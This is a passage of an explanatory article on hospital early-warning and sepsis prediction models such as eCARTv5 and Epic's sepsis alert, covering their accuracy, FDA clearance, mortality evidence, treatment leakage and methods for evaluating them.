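At a given threshold, the ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on how common deterioration is. Suppose two wards each produce 10,000 scores, and the threshold of 93 has a sensitivity of 51.8% and a specificity of 93.1% in both. The first ward has the event rate from the tests, 1.3% of observations. The second has a lower rate of 0.3%, chosen for illustration.

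| | Event rate 1.3% | Event rate 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Scores followed by deterioration | 130 | 30 |
| True alerts | 130 × 0.518 = 67 | 30 × 0.518 = 16 |
| False alerts | 9,870 × 0.069 = 681 | 9,970 × 0.069 = 688 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| False alerts per true alert | 10 | 44 |

The two wards get almost the same number of alerts, but nurses on the quieter ward check about four times as many patients for each one who deteriorates. Those nurses could reasonably conclude that the score is useless, while colleagues elsewhere find it helpful. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more events.

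Sensitivity and specificity change too. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the higher event rate among heart failure patients (2.2%) would give a positive predictive value of 14%. The actual value was 10.6% because specificity fell to 89.8%, as many of these patients have abnormal measurements without deteriorating.

### Six warning scores at Yale

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven sites. MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2 are public scores that assign points for each abnormal vital sign, and a nurse can add up the points by hand. The Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are proprietary computer models.

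To compare alerts fairly, the team set the other scores' moderate-risk thresholds to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 points, and their high-risk thresholds to match its specificity at 7 points. The last column gives the median time from a high-risk alert to the event, counting missed events as zero.

| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, moderate risk | Positive predictive value, high risk | Warning time, hours |
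|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 |

At the moderate threshold, eCARTv5 flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations, counted by stay. These AUROCs are higher than those in the validation study partly because the team drew one random observation per stay, which gives long and complicated stays less weight.

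eCARTv5 ranked first of the six scores and, according to Yale New Haven Health (2024), was the only one to use advanced machine learning. Among the other five, the ranking did not follow the type of model, since a score that a nurse can add up on paper matched one proprietary model and beat the other. eCARTv5's lead can't be credited to boosted trees alone, because it also has many more inputs. No other score in the comparison uses the highest respiratory rate or lowest blood pressure of the past day, and MEWS and the Rothman Index leave out supplementary oxygen. Its improvement over eCARTv2 can't be credited to the type of model alone either, because the new version also has more inputs and more recent data.

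Edelson holds shares in AgileMD, and Edelson and Churpek have a patent on eCART that pays royalties. In the comparison, eCARTv5 was also calculated from stored records, while the two proprietary scores had run live. Live scoring lowered eCARTv5's AUROC by only 0.008 in the earlier test, so this can't explain a lead of more than 0.06. The Epic index's low ranking is less certain. It appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier academic studies, though one of them counted emergency team calls as events, and staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen the index.

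### What the FDA reviewed

The FDA gave eCARTv5 a 510(k) clearance (K233253) in June 2024, which means the agency found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. That device was CLEWICU, which predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive-care patients. AgileMD also cited the Rothman Index software as a precedent for a numerical score.

The clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces include accuracy results for past and live admissions, broken down by disease and race, and mention tests of whether staff can use the display correctly. The rules for this class of device require validation on independent data and figures for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but not evidence that patients do better. The approved use is to help trained staff identify adult ward patients at risk, and no treatment decision should rest on the score alone.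 CHAI's registry entry, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, adds that the product is not cleared for children, intensive care or outpatient clinics.

A hospital can't avoid this kind of review just by describing such a score as advice to doctors. American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, which the agency considers impossible when a decision is time-critical. The January 2026 revision moved the rule about time-critical decisions to a different criterion but kept its effect. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*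 points out that the guidance lists a prediction of risk over the next 24 hours as an example of a regulated function.

The FDA is more lenient with predictions of longer-term risk. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the agency deleted a 2022 statement that disease risk scores could not qualify for the exemption. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules for some of these scores, such as one that predicts future cardiovascular events.

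### Changing a cleared model

The clearance covers a fixed set of trees, which are not updated with data from the patients they score. Performance has not visibly declined so far, with an AUROC of 0.849 for admissions from 2020 to 2023 and 0.824 for earlier ones. However, the training data ran until 2022, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model will perform on later patients.

If AgileMD retrains the model or adds input variables, it must decide whether the change is large enough to need a new 510(k). The FDA's letter points the company to guidance on this decision and requires it to review and document design changes either way. The clearance documents mention no advance plan for updates. A hospital therefore can't refit the leaves to its own patients, as Londschien and colleagues did, and still treat the result as the cleared product. The hospital has more freedom in how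 it responds to an alert, and the thresholds of 93 and 97 are only defaults.

A company can now ask the FDA in advance for permission to make updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company might propose to retrain on the same columns every year and release the new version only if it meets set standards for AUROC and calibration on recent patients. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of a marketing application, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

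The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

### Do fewer patients die?

An accurate alert helps only if staff do something useful that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. The main evidence for eCART comes from a four-hospital study, Winslow, Edelson and colleagues' *The Impact of a Machine Learning Early Warning Score on Hospital Mortality* (2022). It compared the same ten months in two consecutive years. In the first year, the system calculated scores but did not show them to staff. In the second, a score in the top 5% prompted a doctor to assess the patient for intensive care, and a score just below that prompted nurses to measure vital signs every two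 hours and call a doctor.

The hospitals in this study used eCARTv2, not the boosted-tree model named in the section title. Reagan-Udall Foundation's *A Rapid Diagnostic of Risk in Hospitalized Patients With COVID-19, Sepsis* describes eCARTv2 as a logistic regression with 27 variables and cubic splines, which are smooth curves that let risk rise at both high and low values of a variable.

Among the 6,681 patients with raised scores, mortality fell from 13.9% to 8.8%. More patients went to intensive care, and they went sooner, so the alerts could plausibly have saved lives. But mortality also fell from 0.49% to 0.26% among patients with average scores, for whom the programme did nothing. That drop was at least as large in relative terms, so something else probably improved survival too. The published death rates also imply that the high-risk group made up about half of the patients with raised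 scores in the first year and 43% in the second. With the first year's mix, mortality in the second year would have been about 9.9% rather than 8.8%.

A conference abstract, *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, compares results from seven hospitals in the 12 months before they introduced the FDA-cleared version with results from 12 months afterwards. Among patients who scored at least 93 for an hour or more, mortality fell from 12.1% to 10.3%, and the abstract attributes 270 fewer deaths to the programme.

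That estimate is probably too high. The share of patients who met the criterion rose from 15.6% to 17.5%. If the additional patients were less ill, the death rate in this group would fall even if nobody's care improved. Mortality among the other patients rose slightly, from 0.18% to 0.22%. Across both groups, mortality was about 2.04% before and 1.98% after, or roughly 50 fewer deaths, which chance could explain. The programme may still have helped if the hospitals were treating sicker patients in the second period, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether it did.

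NEJM Journal Watch summarises a randomised trial of a machine-learning model, different from eCARTv5, that analysed nurses' documentation. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in the units that used the model and 0.95% in the others. This is good evidence that a warning system can reduce deaths, but the result is specific to that model and the care around it. For eCARTv5, the Reagan-Udall Foundation record describes a study comparing hospitals that use the score with hospitals that don't, but it doesn't mention random assignment.

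### From an alert to a treatment

eCARTv5 tells staff which patient to check but not what is wrong. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) tests whether models can suggest the next step. Doctors reviewed 3,995 stays flagged by an earlier eCART version, found a true deterioration in 2,480 of them, and recorded which treatments each of these patients needed. The researchers trained models on 1,858 of the stays and tested them on 622 from another health system.

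The comparison included XGBoost, logistic regression and two versions of a recurrent network, one trained separately for each treatment and one trained on all ten together. XGBoost and the regression used the latest measurements and summaries of the past day, while the networks processed the measurements in time order. The AUROCs are averages over the ten treatments, weighted by the number of patients who needed each one. The last column excludes patients who had received the treatment in the previous 48 hours.

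| Model | All test patients | Not yet treated |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of all models | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| XGBoost | 0.769 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.720 |
| Recurrent network, all treatments together | 0.749 | 0.712 |
| Recurrent network, one per treatment | 0.744 | 0.699 |

XGBoost was the best single model for five of the ten treatments, so its lead is modest. With fewer than 2,000 training patients, the networks had little chance to learn useful patterns over time. XGBoost and logistic regression were also well calibrated, but the networks were not, probably in part because the researchers gave rare treatments extra weight when training them.

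The lower figures for untreated patients are more relevant because a suggestion is most useful before treatment starts. Heparin, for instance, changes a clotting test that the models use, so a model can appear to predict the need for an anticoagulant when it has detected that the patient is already taking one. The room for improvement also varies by treatment. Of the test patients who needed antimicrobial drugs, 72% had received some before the alert, compared with 12% of those who needed drugs to support their blood pressure or heart.

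## The Epic sepsis alert and its second version

eCART's developers replaced a logistic regression with boosted trees, and Epic Systems has made the same change to a far more common alert. Epic's electronic record software runs in 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The software can give every adult patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100, recalculate it every 15 minutes and alert staff when it passes a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe version 1, from 2018, as a penalised logistic regression and version 2, from 2022, as gradient-boosted trees. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

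Comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because Epic also changed the outcome, the inputs and the training data. An alert can fail because of any of these, or because of how a hospital uses it, and much of what went wrong with version 1 had little to do with its use of logistic regression.

### Version 1 at Michigan

The best-known test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which Wong, Otles and colleagues published in 2021. It covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

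| Measure | Stays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 | 18% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552 | 33% |
| Alerts followed by sepsis (positive predictive value) | 843 of 6,971 | 12% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 of 2,552 | 7% |

The last row matters most because it shows the patients the alert could have helped. There was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

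The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's reply that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more possible cases. But a higher threshold would catch fewer than a third of the sepsis cases and leave the AUROC unchanged. Epic's point about tuning is stronger if tuning includes refitting the model to local patients, which can change how the model ranks them.

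Version 1 also performed poorly outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic had defined the model's target. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and had set its onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, as boosted trees trained on the same target would have.

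### How a doctor's suspicion becomes a prediction

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Mrs Keller's Tuesday morning shows why this is a problem. The scores below are invented.

1. At 07:10 a doctor notices her rising pulse, suspects sepsis, and orders a lactate test, blood cultures and a stronger antibiotic.
2. The antibiotic order reaches her record. Patients with such orders often had sepsis in the training data, so her score rises from 4 to 9.
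3. At 07:15 the score is above the threshold of 6, and the system sends an alert.
4. At 08:25 the laboratory files her lactate result, and her record now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

An evaluation that counts every alert before 08:25 would record this one as a correct warning, 70 minutes ahead. But the doctor had acted five minutes before the alert, so she learned nothing new from it. This is treatment leakage, in which information about the clinicians' response gets into a prediction that is supposed to come before it.

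In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the Epic sepsis alert using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The team took the highest score in each stay, first using all the scores and then only those from before these orders.

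| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.53 when the team removed only the scores after a blood culture order, and 0.61 when the team removed only those after a fluid order. Doctors often order blood cultures because they strongly suspect an infection, so the order reflects much of their judgement.

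Leakage does not explain the whole fall in version 1's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are harder, and the records had a median of 22 orders at that earlier point, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without order data. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, the remaining 0.06 or so of version 1's 0.15 drop would come from its reliance on what clinicians did.

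The method may also have lowered both AUROCs. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so they had few scores before that. For patients who had neither sepsis nor any of the orders, the method used scores from the whole stay, which gave them more chances of a high score. This could explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

### What Epic changed

According to Epic documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company recommended training the new model on each hospital's own data and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The table combines the published descriptions of the two versions.

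| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Penalised logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| Outcome | Billing codes, with onset at the clinician's action | Sepsis-3 criteria |
| Inputs | Included antibiotics | 66 features from 900 candidate variables |
| Training data | Three health systems, fixed weights | Three health systems, then usually local patients |

Sepsis-3 is an international definition of sepsis from 2016. In practice, researchers look for a suspected infection, shown by a body fluid culture and antibiotics, together with a clear worsening of organ function. Wong and colleagues write that version 2 addressed earlier concerns about the method, and they list the use of antibiotics as predictors as a possible cause of version 1's poor results. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) list medication administration and procedures among version 2's inputs in *Performance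 of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Information about treatment can therefore still reach the model.

The new target still depends on clinicians, because a patient who never has a culture or antibiotics cannot meet it. It may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than those on a busy ward, but an alert three hours before the official onset may still come after a good doctor would have acted.

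### How version 2 performs

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 visits to four health systems, including emergency visits that ended without admission. Each system had fitted version 2 to its own past patients. Version 2's alerts were live, while version 1 ran silently. The second AUROC column uses only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The positive predictive values are for a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

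| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Median stay without sepsis, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 0.7 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 1.0 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 0.2 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 0.2 |

Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on these patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and its ranking of patients barely worsened when the team excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. The main failure of version 1 therefore seems much smaller in version 2.

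The results leave out some patients, however. On Epic's advice, the team ignored first-hour scores for patients who did not yet have a blood count, because those scores were unreliable. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing the scores to clinicians. They trained it on about 250,000 local visits from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from 2024. They used the same scores to compare three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (the federal definition for hospital quality reporting), and Adult Sepsis Event (the one for public health surveillance).

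| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, so AUROCs from studies that define sepsis differently are a poor basis for comparing models. The mix of patients matters at least as much. Two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of these patients were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. This figure is fairer to compare with version 1's 0.63 at Michigan, which also came from admitted patients.

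At a threshold of 9, version 2 caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The score is not a probability. When read as a percentage, it differed from the observed risk by about five points on average, whereas predicting 0% for everyone would have differed by only 2.9 points.

Removing scores after orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Removing scores after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75, which fits poorly with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not significantly worsen. However, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The remaining patients probably included a larger share with sepsis, so part of the drop in AUROC may have occurred because those without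 sepsis were harder to distinguish from those with it.

### One score per visit or every score

These AUROCs use one score per visit, usually the highest, but staff see scores all day, and a patient who stays five days gets about 480. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined how much this difference matters in 31,951 hospital visits at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. They used the general version 2, without local training, and kept its scores hidden from staff.

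| Evaluation | AUROC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score per visit | 0.86 | 6 |
| Repeated predictions, sepsis within eight hours | 0.62 | 24 |
| The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 | – |

For patients with sepsis, the per-visit method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay did not count. For patients without sepsis, it took the highest score from the whole visit, but half of those visits lasted less than 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Both choices make the model look better. Consistent with this, AUROCs were highest at the two of the four health systems where patients without sepsis had the shortest visits. Wong and colleagues offer other explanations, including that sepsis is easier to detect when it begins before admission.

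The 0.62 figure may be unusually harsh. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.84, but their model was trained locally. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after arrival, so a model could not score higher by using the fact that sepsis is most common soon after arrival. Wong and colleagues' equivalent results, over 12 hours, ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, with 21 to 35 alerts to check for each case of sepsis.

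Muting reduces the number of alerts but can also block useful ones. If an alert at 08:00 mutes the system until 16:00 and sepsis begins at 19:00, the alert counts as false because it came 11 hours before onset. A high score between 11:00 and 16:00 would have counted as correct, but staff never see it. This problem comes from how the model is used, and a better algorithm would only partly fix it.

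### How much of the gain came from the trees

None of these studies compared version 2 with a logistic regression trained on the same inputs, outcome and local patients, so none isolated the effect of the algorithm. Wong and colleagues compared version 2, which was fitted to local patients, with version 1, whose weights Epic had fixed years earlier. They judged both by a sepsis definition that Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1.

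In an earlier emergency department study by Currey and Tarabichi (2025), *External validation of a widely available, localizable sepsis early detection model*, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 and version 1 had 0.77. When researchers gave boosted trees and logistic regression the same columns and tested them at the hospitals that supplied the training data, the trees' AUROC was typically 0.01 to 0.05 higher. If the same holds for sepsis, this rough comparison suggests that most of the 0.13 gain came from changes other than the switch from logistic regression to boosted trees.

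Local training probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the general version reached 0.86 at Tufts. The new target and inputs seem more important, although the comparison is uncertain because the patients differed. Boosted trees had one practical benefit. At Mass General Brigham, the model could use nearly all missing values as they were, and the team filled in only blank oxygen readings, with "room air".

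### When treatment makes a disease look protective

In version 1, treatment revealed the outcome to the model. Treatment can also mislead a model by changing the outcome. The standard example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which predicted death among 14,199 patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma died less often than the others because doctors knew they were in danger, often sent them straight to intensive care, and treated them thoroughly.

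The pattern in the data was real, and a model that learned it would predict correctly as long as care stayed the same. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses its predictions to decide who gets that care. If the hospital sends home the patients predicted to be low-risk, patients with asthma lose the treatment that made their risk low.

Researchers had first encountered the problem in the 1990s, when a neural network was the most accurate of several models for predicting risk in pneumonia patients. A separate set of learned rules linked asthma to lower risk. The network had probably learned the same pattern and others that nobody had found, so the team judged it too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression.

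Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine, the additive boosted-tree model that Bohlen and colleagues tested in Dresden and Boston. Each small tree may use only one column. The trees that use age add up to a single curve for age, those that use asthma add up to a single number, and so on:

log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of columns

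Anyone can plot these terms and check them against medical knowledge. Suppose everything else about a patient gives a log-odds of −1.7, a risk of 15%, and the asthma term is −0.6. The prediction becomes −2.3, or 9%. If the hospital treats patients with a risk below 10% at home, it would send this patient home only because of the asthma term. A doctor who sees the term can set it to zero, which returns the predicted risk to 15%. Even that may be too low, because the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

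In an ordinary LightGBM model, splits on asthma can be scattered over hundreds of trees, each below splits on other columns, so no single number gives the effect of asthma. SHAP values would probably show that asthma lowers the average prediction, but they would not provide a term to edit. Deleting the asthma column might not help, since the trees could recover much of the pattern from inhaler prescriptions. A neural network has the same problem. The additive model is easier to interpret, and its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for an unrestricted boosted ensemble.

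An additive model makes such a pattern visible, but a person still has to recognise it as wrong. An additive model would not have fixed the Epic alert, whose first version was already a regression with one weight per input. Epic said customers could see the full formula, according to Fierce Healthcare. But a positive weight on antibiotics looks medically reasonable, and only the timing of the orders shows that it adds little.

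### Checks before and after an alert goes live

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live data for several months but hides the scores, as the Mass General Brigham and Tufts teams did. This tests the real data feeds while the alerts cannot yet influence care. A silent trial is best run before any similar alert is in use. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals already depended on the alerts.

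The evaluation should exclude every score after the first order that suggests clinicians suspected sepsis, whether that order was for lactate, cultures or antibiotics. Comparing the alert with a simple model that doesn't use order data, like the one at Michigan, helps to distinguish leakage from the ordinary difficulty of predicting earlier. The hospital should also count how many septic patients had an alert before anyone had acted, since the alert could speed up treatment only in those cases.

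**Local testing.** The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems, even after local fitting, so a threshold taken from another site can fail badly. Hospital-wide results can also hide weaker performance in some units. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. In a statement to TechTarget about a critical review of its prediction tools, Epic said that most of the studies in the review covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each site.

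When staff respond to an alert, they change the outcomes the hospital uses to monitor its accuracy. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert and 20 of them would develop sepsis without any response. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis in eight of them, the measured positive predictive value falls from 20% to 12%, even though the alert helped. The response can also raise the measured value. If staff instead order cultures and antibiotics for ten of the other 80 patients, whose organs are failing for another reason, those ten now meet the Sepsis-3 criteria and the value rises from 20% to 30%.

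Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect could have inflated their results. It would have favoured version 2, whose alerts staff could see. The bias may be small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites and version 1 had already been sending alerts there.

A hospital therefore needs to track the time to antibiotics, antibiotic use in patients without sepsis, and deaths, as well as the score itself. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes with the Epic alert. In that study, the odds of death among a hospital's sepsis patients were 44% lower after the hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. The study identified sepsis from billing codes and, like the before-and-after comparisons for eCART, may have included milder cases in the second period. Introducing the alert ward by ward in random order would give a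 more reliable comparison.

If early treatment keeps many flagged patients from developing sepsis, a model retrained on their records will predict low risk for similar patients, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. The hospital should at least record when each alert appeared and what staff did next, and test the retrained model on patients treated before the alert was introduced or in wards that do not use it.
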